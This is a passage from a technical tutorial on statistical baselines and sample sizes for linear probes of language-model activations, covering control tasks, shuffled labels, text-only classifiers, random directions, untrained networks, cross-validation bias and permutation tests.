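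A restricted shuffle can test for a confound if the researcher can identify it. She shuffles labels only among statements that share the suspected feature, which preserves the link between that feature and the label. In the example, every statement with "not" is false, so shuffling labels within that group changes nothing, and the control score is 1, the same as the real score. Mehrafarin and Konstas's within-position control is a restricted shuffle with token position as the suspected feature.

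### Text-only baselines

If a text-only baseline matches the probe, the content of the prompts is enough to explain the score.

Noël's classifier used a standard set of 400 prompts for measuring evaluation awareness. The prompts labelled "testing" are synthetic multiple-choice questions, and those labelled "deployment" are real user requests. The classifier was given the counts of 725 words and relied on words such as "choice" and "would" for the first class and "write" and "message" for the second. Prompt length alone gave a score of only 0.595. A standard set of harmful and harmless instructions for studying refusal was just as easy to separate, with scores of 0.993 from word counts and 0.799 from length.

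The word-count classifier was trained on labelled prompts from the same set, while the published probes used directions from other prompts without using these labels, so Noël doesn't claim that the word counts beat the probes. A fair comparison would require training the classifier on those other prompts too. The 0.993 still shows that any direction that responds to a prompt's format or source will separate the two classes, so a high probe score on this set is weak evidence that the probe detects anything else.

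*Structured but Silent* reports a more favourable result for probes of the capabilities a request calls for, tested on 220 misleading requests. In one, the user mentions a report called "Current Stock", which suggests that the model must look something up, but the request already states the number the user wants. The probe for Llama 3.1 8B was right about the misleading aspect in 79.09% of cases, compared with about 62% for three text classifiers trained on the same 1,600 requests.

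| What the misleading wording concerns | Probe | Word counts | Word and character sequences | Sentence embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the request needs outside information | 72.7% | 61.0% | 64.9% | 55.8% |
| Whether it needs calculation or other processing | 67.1% | 44.3% | 44.3% | 55.7% |
| Whether it changes something in the world | 97.3% | 79.5% | 76.7% | 75.3% |

The probe clearly uses more than keywords. But the researchers had these requests written to make surface cues misleading, so classifiers that depend on those cues were bound to do badly. A 17-point lead over them doesn't rule out that another text classifier could match the probe.

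A strong enough text-only classifier could always match the probe's score. For example, a copy of Llama with the probe attached takes in text and returns labels, so it is itself a text-only classifier, and it gets the same score as the probe. For the same reason, losing to a strong baseline doesn't show that the state is absent. A large language model may judge whether statements are true better than any probe on a small model can, but the small model may still have beliefs, some of them wrong. A text-only baseline is most useful when it tests for a particular shortcut. A researcher who suspects that the probe relies on length, keywords or layout can build a classifier from those features, and a probe that does much better must be using something else.

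The text classifiers also change how to interpret another result in *Structured but Silent*. The researchers gave the models four worked examples and asked them to classify the requests themselves. On the ordinary test set, Llama got all three labels right for 68.0% of requests, compared with 94.0% for the probe. The paper concludes that this information is more accessible in the model's activations than in its answers. But the best text classifier reached 86.0%, so 18 of the 26 points between Llama and the probe can be gained without using activations. The difference in labelled examples could explain much of the gap, since the probe and the text classifiers learned from 1,600 and the prompt contained four.

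### Labels that come from the activations

Researchers can try to avoid the problem by taking the labels from the model's activations instead of from the text. Li Ji-An and colleagues did this in 2025 to test whether models can monitor their own activity. They ran a model on sentences about everyday actions, measured each sentence's activation along a chosen direction, and used the measurements to divide the sentences into two groups. They showed the model example sentences with their group labels and asked it to label new ones. They took its success as evidence that the model has access to its own activations.

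Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that such labels may still be predictable from the text. For directions along which the activations varied most, they trained a linear classifier to predict the labels from each sentence's average token embedding. The classifier usually matched or beat the model's own answers, for both Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B.

Ji-An and colleagues also used a direction from a probe for moral violations. Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels before training this probe. The resulting direction still gives every sentence a score, but the score no longer tracks morality. The models' accuracy in predicting this score fell close to what they would get by always naming the more common group.

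Their general point follows from the data-processing inequality, which applies to activations and to any label computed from them. Taking the label from inside the model therefore doesn't rule out an explanation from the text. Strictly, the shuffled direction's labels are also a function of the text, and the shuffle only makes them hard to predict, although Singh and colleagues say the text carries almost no information about that direction. The models may have failed because they lack access to their activations, or because they had too few examples to learn an arbitrary direction. A probe trained on the same few labelled activations would show whether the direction could be learned from that many examples.

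Singh and colleagues also re-examined a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which the prompt contradicts a fact the model knows, such as by claiming that the capital of France is Rome. The labels record, on a three-level scale, how strongly each belief is present in the activations. A classifier given only the embeddings of "France" and "Rome" predicted the level for the original belief with an accuracy of 0.50 in Llama 3-70B and 0.57 in Gemma 3-27B. The models themselves scored 0.46 and 0.48, and always choosing the most common level would have scored 0.42.

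This comparison favours the classifier, which had 450 training examples while the models had 30. For the belief the prompt suggested, no method beat always guessing the most common level, which scored 0.57. The result shows that two names partly predict a supposedly internal label, but not that the models rely on the names.

### What the output probabilities already show

An output baseline predicts the labels from the model's output probabilities, without using the activations. It tests whether a probe measures only the model's confidence. *Detection Without Correction* (2026), a study of probes for false answers in seven models, uses two such baselines. Its confidence score multiplies the probabilities of the answer's tokens and adjusts for length. Its entropy score averages how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

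Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, measured how much of a probe's signal such measures can explain. The probe predicted per-token loss, which is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. In GPT-2, probe score and loss had a rank correlation of 0.514. But a model's confidence also predicts its loss, and a probe can easily detect confidence. A partial correlation removes this shared part. If $s$ is the probe score, $\ell$ the loss and $c$ the confidence,

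$$r_{s\ell \cdot c} = \frac{r_{s\ell} - r_{sc}\,r_{\ell c}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{sc}^2)(1 - r_{\ell c}^2)}}.$$

Suppose score and loss correlate at 0.5, and each correlates with confidence at 0.6 once the signs are aligned. The partial correlation controlling for confidence is then $(0.5 - 0.36)/0.64$, or about 0.22, which is less than half the original correlation.

In GPT-2, the correlation fell from 0.514 to 0.289 when Carmichael controlled for the model's confidence, measured as its highest next-token probability. Also controlling for the activation's length made no difference, and adding the entropy of the output reduced the correlation to 0.211. Across 14 models, the controls for confidence and length removed 60.3% of the correlation on average, with a range of 44% to 76%. GPT-2 was at the low end of that range.

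Carmichael then added a stricter control, a small network that predicts the loss from the last layer's activations. A correlation of 0.140 remained at GPT-2's eighth layer, so that layer holds some information that the network couldn't recover from the last one. In Llama 3.2 3B, only 0.091 remained under the standard controls, and a nonlinear control for confidence and length reduced it to −0.005. Training probes on shuffled labels helps show whether a small remaining correlation is due to chance. In Pythia 1.4B, where 0.106 remained, the real probe beat all ten probes trained on shuffled labels, which averaged −0.002, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

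An output baseline is harder to beat for some labels than for others. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that six summaries of the answer's token log-probabilities, including their average, minimum and variance, explained only 4.9% of the variation in the confidence that models state in words. The ratings were not just noise, because a rating from one run explained about 40% of the variation in a second rating of the same answer. Token probabilities could therefore be an easy baseline to beat for a probe of stated confidence, but they are a hard one for a probe of loss. A researcher should choose the output measure closest to her label. For lies, that may be the model's tendency to admit lying when asked, which matched the probes' median AUROC in Hollinsworth and colleagues' main test.

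A probe that adds no information beyond the output probabilities may still detect a real state, because controlling for confidence, like balancing the data on it, can remove the state's own effect. Such a probe is redundant for monitoring a model, except that it can give a warning before the model generates any of its answer. *Detection Without Correction* points out this advantage, since both of its output measures require the answer first.

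### Directions without content

Some combinations of test set and scoring rule give a high score to almost any direction. Researchers can check for this by replacing the probe's direction with one that carries no information about the state, while keeping the activations, test prompts and scoring rule the same.

Noël did this for evaluation-awareness scores that Archit Manek had published for four Qwen2.5 models. Manek's direction came from 204 questions, each in two versions with the answer letter swapped. For question $i$, let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the activations of the two versions. The published direction is the average of the differences $a_i - b_i$. Noël kept the same differences but reversed each one at random before averaging:

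$$d(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,(a_i - b_i), \qquad s_i = +1 \text{ or } -1.$$

Anything that all the differences have in common mostly cancels. With 204 questions, it typically shrinks to $1/\sqrt{204}$ of its size, or about 7%.

The published score is the largest distance between the AUROC and 0.5 at any layer. For Qwen2.5-7B it was 0.190, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.69 (or 0.31, since the rule ignores the sign). Manek's released code contains two prompt layouts and doesn't record which one produced the published results. The content-free directions averaged 0.220 with one layout and 0.203 with the other, both higher than the real direction's score. Across the four models and two layouts, their averages were between 70% and 116% of the published scores. The published score was at least two standard deviations above the content-free average for one model under the first layout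 and for two other models under the second, but for no model under both.

The scoring rule is partly responsible. It counts an AUROC of 0.4 as highly as one of 0.6 and then picks the best layer, so random variation can only raise the score. But a single random direction at a single layer also did better than chance, and Noël gives a reason. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the average activations of the two classes, $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the activations within a class, and $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ their total variance over all $D$ dimensions. Along a random direction, the expected squared difference is $\lVert\delta\rVert^2/D$ and the expected variance is $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)/D$. The dimension cancels from their ratio, which leaves

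$$d'^2 \approx \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}, \qquad \text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $d'$ is the distance between the classes in standard deviations and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A ratio of 1/16 gives an AUROC of 0.57. If the classes differed along only one of 4,096 equally variable dimensions, by one standard deviation, the ratio would be 1/4,096 and the AUROC about 0.504. Noël measured ratios 100 to 1,000 times larger than in that second case. The formula predicted an average AUROC of 0.570, and the observed average was 0.599. It didn't predict which models would score higher, so it explains the rough size of the effect and no more.

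The choice of content-free direction also matters. Noël generated random vectors without using any prompts, and made the vectors at neighbouring layers as similar as real directions are. Across more distant layers, the random vectors still became dissimilar faster than real directions do, which gave them more independent chances to reach a high maximum. Noël's own directions scored below the average for these vectors in six of seven models, but below the average for the sign-flipped directions in only three. The sign-flipped directions are the better control because they preserve more of the original procedure, and because a control that scores too high makes it easy to dismiss a real signal.

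In other studies, random directions score close to zero. Carmichael's untrained probes had partial correlations between −0.055 and 0.023 in 14 models, under a scoring rule that controls for confidence and keeps the sign. Researchers therefore have to measure this floor for each test set and scoring rule. A score above the floor doesn't prove that the state is present, because random signs cancel whatever the pairs have in common, including any systematic difference in wording as well as the state.

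### Networks without training

In 2009, researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. They found "active" regions because they deliberately didn't correct for the number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with a BERT model whose weights are random. Using the model's activations averaged over each of 300 sentences from film reviews, a simple probe still predicted better than chance whether a sentence was positive or negative.

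Probing an untrained network keeps the architecture, text, labels and probe the same but removes everything the model has learned. The probe can still score well, because each word has its own vector, even if that vector is random, and the probe can learn which vectors tend to occur in negative reviews. Li and colleagues' results for random GPT-2 fit this explanation. Their linear probe tagged 38.8% of words correctly, about three times the 12.6% it would get by always choosing the most common tag. It reached 35.8% on the control task, where only word identity helps, so it had learned little beyond recognising words.

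Random layers can even make a new variable available to a linear probe. Let $a$ and $b$ be two features that are each 0 or 1, and let the label be their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. No linear probe can compute XOR from $a$ and $b$. But suppose a layer happens to contain the unit

$$z = \max(0,\ a + b - 1),$$

which is 1 only when both features are 1. Then $a + b - 2z$ equals the XOR exactly, and a linear probe can read it. A wide random layer contains many units that combine features in roughly this way. Before concluding that a model has learned to compute such a combination, a researcher should reset the model's weights to random values and train the same probe again.

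*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several milder alternatives to resetting the whole network, and each suits a different question:

- Reinitialising a single block, while keeping the rest, shows whether that block's training matters.
- A partially trained checkpoint shows whether the information was already there early in training.
- A random rotation of the activations preserves everything a linear probe can use, since the probe's weights can rotate along with them. It can therefore test claims about individual neurons but not claims about linear decodability.

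The paper reports that comparing probes with randomised networks eliminates some false discoveries and substantially reduces other effects, but calls this a low bar. Training makes topic and format easier to read from the activations, along with any belief the model may have. A probe that detects multiple-choice layout could therefore do much better on a trained model than on a random one, and the comparison would not reveal the confound.

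No single baseline covers every rival explanation, and none of them shows whether the result would hold under a different prompt wording.

| Baseline | Keeps | Removes | Rival explanation it tests | What a probe that beats it may still detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control task | Activations; words, tasks or positions that recur | Link between labels and meaning | The probe memorised the labels | Any difference in content |
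| Shuffled labels | Activations, class sizes, the whole analysis | Every link between labels and activations | Chance | Any confound |
| Shuffle within groups | Link between one suspect feature and the label | Other links between labels and activations | That feature | Other confounds |
| Text-only classifier | Text and labels | Activations | Content that the classifier can read | Content too subtle for the classifier |
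| Output probabilities | Labels and the model's output probabilities | Activations | The model's confidence | Text features that don't affect the output |
| Content-free direction | Activations, test set, scoring rule | Meaning of the direction | A test that rewards almost any direction | Wording of the prompts that produced the direction |
| Untrained network | Architecture, text, labels, probe | Everything the model learned | Word identity and random mixing | Text features that training makes easier to read |

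## How many examples a probe study needs

A probe study needs enough training examples for the probe to find a good direction; otherwise the researcher may miss a state that the model has. It also needs enough test examples to measure the probe's score precisely, so that she can tell a good probe from one that scored well by chance.

### Why a perfect training score means nothing

In 1965, Thomas Cover counted how many labellings of a set of points a linear classifier can reproduce. Take $n$ points in $D$ dimensions, in general position, which in a plane means that no three lie on a line. There are $2^n$ ways to give each point one of two labels. The number that a linear classifier can separate perfectly is

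$$C(n, D) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{D}\binom{n-1}{k}.$$

If $n$ is at most $D+1$, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and equals $2^{n-1}$, so $C(n,D) = 2^n$ and the classifier can reproduce every labelling. For example, a straight line can reproduce all eight labellings of three points in a plane, but only 14 of the 16 labellings of four points. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions are the XOR patterns, in which each corner shares a label only with the opposite corner. At $n = 2(D+1)$, the classifier can reproduce exactly half of all labellings.

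For activations with 8,192 entries, a linear probe can therefore fit any labelling of up to 8,193 examples, and half of all possible labellings of 16,386 examples. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) used 100 examples. Its prompts asked for things that conflict mildly with a model's trained values, such as a message with an unkind premise. Llama 3.3 70B asked a clarifying question in response to 42 prompts and responded in some other way to 58. The probe had to use the activation at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the model would ask a clarifying question.

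With five-fold cross-validation, each probe trains on just 80 of these prompts, so Jalal-Kamali reports only held-out scores. Balanced accuracy was 0.63 at the first layer and stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 in the second half of the network.

### Keeping the probe simple

When a probe can separate its training data, ordinary logistic regression has no best solution. Doubling all the weights of a separating probe moves every training probability closer to 0 or 1 and lowers the loss, so the weights grow until the software stops. Regularisation prevents this by adding a penalty for large weights:

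$$\min_{w,b}\ \text{loss}(w, b) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2.$$

The effect is easiest to see in ridge regression, which uses squared error as the loss. Suppose the training activations have a total squared spread of $s^2$ along one of their principal directions. The penalty multiplies the probe's weight in that direction by

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + \lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 100$, a direction with a spread of 1,000 keeps 91% of its weight and one with a spread of 10 keeps 9%. The probe then depends mainly on directions where the activations vary a lot, and a few odd examples have less influence there. But if a state is encoded in a low-variance direction, the weight on that direction shrinks too.

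The choice of $\lambda$ can change a result considerably. In *Same Evidence, Different Target*, Kong and Li (2026) trained probes on 144 prompts to predict whether a piece of evidence supports a causal claim, counts against it, leaves it unresolved or addresses a different question. With $\lambda$ fixed at 100, balanced accuracy on separate test prompts was between 0.654 and 0.659 for three models. When they chose $\lambda$ by cross-validation on the training prompts, the score for Qwen3-8B rose from 0.658 to 0.774, while the score for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.659 to 0.632. A reader who saw only the cross-validated scores might conclude that Qwen3-8B represents these distinctions better, although the two models scored almost the same with $\lambda$ fixed.

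A researcher who tries several penalties and reports the best test score has used the test data to design the probe. Nested cross-validation avoids this. Jalal-Kamali set aside 20 of the 100 prompts, used cross-validation within the other 80 to choose the penalty, trained a probe with that penalty on all 80, and tested it on the 20 set aside. Jalal-Kamali repeated this for each fifth of the prompts, so the five probes could have different penalties.

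Another way to limit the probe is to give it fewer inputs. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which the activations vary most and discards the rest. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* used PCA to reduce the 10,752 activation entries from three token positions in Gemma-2-9B to 128 components. By Cover's formula, a probe with 128 inputs can fit any labelling of 129 examples and half the labellings of 258. With 1,600 training examples, it has practically no chance of fitting random labels perfectly. But at layer 22, the 128 components kept only 52.7% of the variance, and a state that lies mostly in the discarded 47.3% would be hard to find.

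PCA ignores the labels, so it can't favour directions that happen to match them. Selecting the activation entries that correlate best with the label is riskier. With 100 examples and random labels, each entry's correlation with the label has a standard deviation of about 0.1, and the largest of 8,192 independent correlations would typically be around 0.4. If the researcher selects entries using all 100 examples and then cross-validates, the held-out examples have already influenced the selection, and the probe can score highly even with random labels. To avoid this, the researcher has to repeat the selection within each fold, using only the training examples.

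### How scores improve with more training data

A probe with too little training data can fail even if the model clearly represents the state. Suppose the activations of the two conditions form round clouds in 8,192 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and centres a distance $\delta = 4$ apart. A probe that used the ideal direction would be right 98% of the time. The researcher has to estimate this direction from $n$ examples per condition, and the errors in her two averages add about $2D/n$ to the squared length of their difference. The cosine between the estimated and ideal directions, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated, is then about

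$$\cos\theta = \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\delta^2 + 2D/n}}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta\cos\theta}{2}\right).$$

| Training examples per condition | Cosine with the ideal direction | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.22 | 67% |
| 500 | 0.57 | 87% |
| 5,000 | 0.91 | 97% |

Real activations can give a much more accurate direction from the same number of examples, because most of their variation lies in few directions. Jalal-Kamali split the 100 prompts into halves and computed a difference-in-means direction from each. The two directions had a cosine of 0.82, whereas the round clouds would have given less than 0.05. If the errors in the two halves are unrelated, this cosine is roughly the product of each direction's cosine with the one that unlimited data would give. Each direction would therefore have a cosine of about 0.9 with the unlimited-data direction, from only 50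 prompts.

In the same comparison, directions fitted by ridge regression had a cosine of only 0.29. Yet they separated the held-out prompts about as well as the difference in means did, with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.91, compared with 0.89 and 0.96. Many different directions can separate the same two groups, so a good test score doesn't show that the direction is stable, which matters to anyone who plans to steer with it or interpret it.

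A learning curve, which plots the held-out score against the number of training examples, can show whether more training data would help. If the curve is still rising at the largest size tested, a low score is poor evidence that the state is absent. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* compares two points on such a curve. The experimenters altered one step of a model's reasoning and used probes to predict whether the model would ignore the change, correct it or follow it to a wrong answer. Raising the dataset from 2,000 to 5,000 examples changed the accuracy of the three-way probe from 75.3% to 74.3%, and that of a probe for followed errors from 86.2% to 87.5%. The number of examples evidently did not limit these probes. Noisy labels may have, since the labels matched the consensus of two human annotators in only 76% of a sample of 500.

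A text-only baseline can need more examples than the probe to reach its full accuracy. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, measured this while developing a test for whether a model saw benchmark questions during training. The test checks whether a probe separates the suspect questions from unseen ones better than text features can. In simulations with no such signal, Braun varied the number of text features while keeping the underlying difference between the two sets equally large. The baseline's balanced accuracy was 0.652 with 96 features but only 0.570 with 1,200, because the classifier had to estimate more weights from the same number of examples. The simulated activations had only 96 dimensions, so the probe didn't have this problem, and the test's false positive rate rose from 3% to 99%.

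A probe's lead over a classifier that uses thousands of word counts may mean only that the classifier needed more data. If the lead shrinks as both receive more examples, the researcher hasn't yet measured what the activations add. Giving the two unequal amounts of data makes the problem worse. In one of Braun's simulations, computing the baseline from half as many items raised the false-positive rate from 6.7% to 21.7%.

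### How many test examples it takes to beat chance

Suppose a researcher tests a trained probe on new, independent items, half from each condition. If the probe has learned nothing, it has a 50% chance of getting each item right. Its probability of getting at least 14 of 20 right is then 5.8%, and at least 15 is 2.1%. To beat chance at a one-sided 5% level, the probe therefore needs at least 15 of 20 right, or 75%. With 100 items, it needs at least 59.

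She also has to consider power, the probability that a probe with a real signal passes the test. If the true accuracy is $a$, the number of items that gives 80% power is about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 \times 0.5 + 0.842\sqrt{a(1-a)}}{a - 0.5}\right)^2.$$

| True accuracy | Independent test items for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 70% | 37 |
| 60% | 153 |
| 55% | 617 |

Halving the margin over chance roughly quadruples the number of items needed. An exact test may need a few more, because the number of correct answers has to be a whole number. With 20 items, a probe whose true accuracy is 60% gets 15 or more correct only about one time in eight, so falling short of 15 is very weak evidence that the probe performs at chance.

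A test can be large enough to show that a probe beats chance but too small to measure its accuracy precisely. A score of 59 out of 100 has a 95% interval from about 49% to 69%. The interval includes 50% even though the probe passed the test, because the test was one-sided and the interval is two-sided. Measuring an accuracy of 80% to within 3 percentage points takes about 680 items.

The margin over a baseline is even less certain, because both scores vary. Jalal-Kamali trained a second probe on the activations of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model that wrote none of the responses. This probe reached 0.72, presumably because some prompts are more ambiguous than others and any competent model's activations reflect this. The probe on the large model plateaued about 14 points higher. Treating the two scores as independent makes that margin uncertain by roughly 11 points either way. The large model's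 activations probably add some information, but the amount is very uncertain.

For AUROC, the size of the smaller class matters most. If a fixed probe carries no information, its AUROC on $n_1$ positive and $n_0$ negative examples has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1 + n_0 + 1}{12\,n_1 n_0}}.$$

| Positive examples | Negative examples | Approximate AUROC needed to beat chance (one-sided 5%) |
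|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.60 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.55 |

Ten positive and 1,000 negative examples are less informative than 50 of each, so rare behaviour takes many runs to study. If a model shows a behaviour in 2% of its runs, the researcher needs about 2,500 runs to collect 50 positive examples. Llama's split of 42 to 58 was unusually convenient because it was close to even.

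### Why cross-validation makes the error bars too small

The binomial intervals above assume independent trials, but the 100 answers from five-fold cross-validation are not independent. Any two of the five probes share 60 of their 80 training examples, and each example is used to test one probe and train the other four. An unusual example can therefore shift four probes at once, so their errors are related. The intervals also don't account for the different probes that a new set of training examples would have produced.

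Gaël Varoquaux found in *Cross-validation failure* (2018) that the cross-validated accuracy of brain-image classifiers had errors of around 10 percentage points in either direction with 100 examples, and that the standard error across the folds greatly underestimates these errors. Repeating the cross-validation with new random splits reduces only the error that comes from the splitting. Averaging over 50 splits of 100 prompts still leaves the uncertainty that comes from having only 100 prompts.

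Bootstrap intervals can have the same fault. To bootstrap a score, a researcher resamples her test items with replacement many times and recalculates the score each time. If she keeps the trained probe fixed, the interval leaves out the variation from training. In Braun's simulations without a signal, a test based on such a bootstrap gave false positives up to 8.7% of the time at a nominal 5% level. A permutation test that retrained the probe on every shuffle gave them 2% to 2.5% of the time.

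Small balanced datasets can also produce scores well below the 50% expected from guessing, because any accidental imbalance in the training set creates the opposite imbalance in the test set. Suppose a dataset contains three true and three false statements about Peru. If two of the true ones land in the test set, the training set has one true and three false statements. A probe that detects the word "Peru" will learn to associate it with falsehood and get both test statements wrong.

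Leave-one-out cross-validation, which holds out one example at a time, can push a probe's score far below chance. With 50 true and 50 false statements, holding out a true one leaves more false ones in the training set, and vice versa. A probe that always predicts the majority class in its training set therefore scores 0%. Balancing the classes within each fold removes this bias. Keeping all statements about one topic, such as Peru, in the same fold also prevents the probe from being tested on topics it was trained on. Researchers should also compare the probe's score with the average score on shuffled labels, which has the same bias, instead of assuming that chance is 50%.

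### Permutation tests and the choice of layer

A permutation test turns the shuffled-label baseline into a p-value and needs no formula for the error bars. The p-value is calculated as in the comparison with random steering directions, $p = (k+1)/(B+1)$, where $k$ of the $B$ shuffles score at least as high as the real labels. The added 1 counts the real labelling, which is itself one of the possible arrangements. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 0.048 with 20 shuffles, as with 20 random directions, 0.005 with 200 and 0.001 with 1,000. Using few shuffles also makes the estimate imprecise. If the true value is 0.05, an estimate from 200 shuffles has a standard error of 0.015, so another 200 could easily move the result across the 0.05 threshold.

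The test is valid only if each shuffle repeats every choice that depended on the labels, most commonly the choice of layer. Suppose a researcher trains probes at 20 layers and gets the highest accuracy, 0.62, at layer 12. She shuffles the labels 999 times, and only seven shuffles reach 0.62 at layer 12, which gives $p = 0.008$. This value is too low because it ignores that she picked the best of 20 layers. If she also picks the best layer for every shuffle, 89 shuffles might reach 0.62, which gives $p = 0.09$. With 20 independent layers, the chance that at least one would pass a 5% test by luck is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Real layers resemble their neighbours, so the true chance is lower, but still well above 5%.

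Braun writes the correct procedure as

$$T^{(b)} = \max_{\ell}\left[A_\ell\big(y^{(b)}\big) - A_{\text{text}}\big(y^{(b)}\big)\right],$$

where $y^{(b)}$ is the $b$-th shuffling of the labels, $A_\ell$ the probe's balanced accuracy at layer $\ell$, and $A_{\text{text}}$ that of the text features. The maximum is inside the shuffle, so the real maximum competes with other maxima. Braun later dropped this statistic because of the false positives from large text baselines, and tested a fixed weighted sum over all layers instead. Since that is a single number chosen in advance, it needs no correction for the search. Kong and Li avoided the search more simply, by deciding on one layer and token before they looked at the test prompts.

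Jalal-Kamali repeated the nested cross-validation for 200 shuffles at each of 20 layers, but tested each layer separately. From layer 16 on, the real score was higher than all 200 shuffled scores, so $p$ was 0.005 at each of those layers. The simplest correction for choosing among 20 layers is to multiply by 20, which gives 0.10. That correction is too harsh here, because the peak of 0.866 lies about seven standard errors above chance, too far to be explained by luck in 20 attempts. For a peak of 0.62, 200 shuffles per layer would not have been enough to rule out luck.

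Repeating everything can take a long time, since twenty layers, 200 shuffles and five folds require 20,000 probes, even before the inner rounds that choose the penalty. Ridge regression with a fixed penalty is faster because its held-out predictions are $\Pi y$, where $y$ is the list of labels and the matrix $\Pi$ depends only on the activations and the folds. The researcher computes $\Pi$ once and multiplies it by each shuffled list. With 1,000 items per condition and 2,048-dimensional activations, Braun found that 2,000 shuffles took about 2.4 seconds this way, and estimated that retraining all the probes from scratch would take 1.9 hours.

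A permutation test also does not account for uncertainty in any quantity that stays fixed across the shuffles. Braun's final test subtracts a correction that depends on a random split of the comparison items. On real models, changing the split moved the correction more than shuffling the labels moved the test statistic. The study's only significant result had a $p$ of 0.0075 with the correction held fixed and 0.0745 when Braun included the correction's variation.

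### Paraphrases are not independent examples

The numbers so far assume independent items. Researchers often enlarge a dataset by paraphrasing each question several times, but a probe that gets one version right will probably get the others right too. If each question has $m$ versions and $\rho$ is the correlation between the results for two versions of the same question, $n$ items carry as much information about the probe's accuracy as

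$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. This is the effective sample size. For 50 questions with eight paraphrases each and a correlation of 0.5, it is $400/4.5$, or about 89. By the table above, detecting a true accuracy of 60% takes about 153 independent items, so these 400 prompts aren't enough.

| Questions | Versions of each | Prompts | Effective sample size if $\rho = 0.5$ |
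|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 | 400 | 89 |
| 50 | 80 | 4,000 | 99 |
| 100 | 4 | 400 | 160 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 400 |

With 50 questions and a correlation of $\rho = 0.5$ between the probe's results on paraphrases of the same question, the effective sample size cannot exceed $50/0.5 = 100$, however many paraphrases the researcher adds. She can estimate $\rho$ from a pilot by checking how often the probe is right on one version of a question and wrong on another.

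The correlation can also be negative. A minimal pair has one version in each condition, so if the question's topic raises the probe's score for both versions, the probe tends to get one right and the other wrong. These errors partly cancel across pairs, which makes the overall accuracy more precise than it would be with the same number of independent prompts. In either case, the unit to count and resample is the question or the pair. Kong and Li's 98 test prompts form 49 pairs, each from a different study setting, and they resample whole pairs in their bootstrap.

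Related examples must also be kept together, in either the training data or the test data, or the probe may detect the question instead of the state. Kong and Li's 144 training prompts come from 18 scenarios, and they kept each scenario in a single fold when choosing a penalty. In most of the probes in *Learning to Read Out*, prompts that share a noun, a pair of names or a pair of numbers stay in the same fold. This precaution sometimes makes little difference. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, one question could supply up to 15 examples, but splitting by question instead of by example changed accuracy by less than 2 points.

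The researcher also has to shuffle labels by group. Suppose all eight paraphrases of each question share a label. If she shuffles the 400 labels one by one, paraphrases of the same question can receive different labels, and the shuffled scores vary as if the 400 items were independent, with a standard deviation of about 0.025. An accuracy of 0.57 is then 2.8 standard deviations above chance, and $p$ is about 0.003. If she gives all paraphrases of a question the same shuffled label, the standard deviation is closer to 0.053 and $p$ is about 0.09.

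Each of Kong and Li's scenarios contains prompts with different labels, so they couldn't move one label from scenario to scenario. For each shuffle, they instead drew a random relabelling for every scenario, such as exchanging "supports" and "counts against", and applied it to all of that scenario's prompts, so prompts within a scenario that shared a label still shared one afterwards. In 1,000 shuffles, no shuffled score matched the real score for any of the three models. They also tested probes on kinds of evidence absent from the training data, and for one version of this test they chose the penalty again in every shuffle.

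The number of groups limits how small $p$ can be. If a study has only five scenarios and each shuffle either keeps or swaps the two labels in a scenario, there are $2^5 = 32$ arrangements, so the smallest possible $p$ is 1/32, or about 0.03. Drawing 1,000 shuffles doesn't lower this limit, because they repeat the same 32 arrangements.

### Planning a study from a pilot

A researcher who compares two probes, or a probe with a baseline, can run both on the same test items and apply McNemar's test, which uses only the items that one method gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose the probe gets 80 of 100 items right and the baseline 72. If they disagree on 12 items, the probe is right on 10 of these and the baseline on 2, and an exact two-sided test gives $p = 0.04$. If they disagree on 28 items, split 18 to 10, the same eight-point difference gives $p = 0.18$. The required sample size therefore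 depends on both the size of the gap and how often the two methods disagree, and a researcher can estimate both from a pilot.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, proposed a method for this. The researcher runs both probes on a small dataset and measures the gap in accuracy, $g$. She then asks how many training examples would bring each probe within $g/2$ of its best possible accuracy, because then the order of the two can't reverse. A generalisation bound, a theorem about how far a trained classifier can fall short of the best one of its kind, gives the answer:

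$$n = \frac{2\ln(2|\mathcal{F}|/\varepsilon)}{(g/2)^2}.$$

Here $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the number of probes that the computer can represent, and $\varepsilon$, which they set to $10^{-8}$, is the probability that the guarantee fails. The validation and test sets need examples beyond the $n$ used for training. If each is a quarter the size of the training set, the total is $1.5n$.

They tried the method by comparing BERT with GloVe, an older system that gives each word a fixed vector. The probes classified sentences as past or present tense.

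| Test items in the pilot | Gap in accuracy | Recommended training examples |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.0344 | 324,563 |
| 256 | 0.0492 | 158,315 |
| 1,024 | 0.0355 | 303,516 |
| 4,096 | 0.0091 | 4,600,037 |
| 16,384 | 0.0320 | 373,513 |

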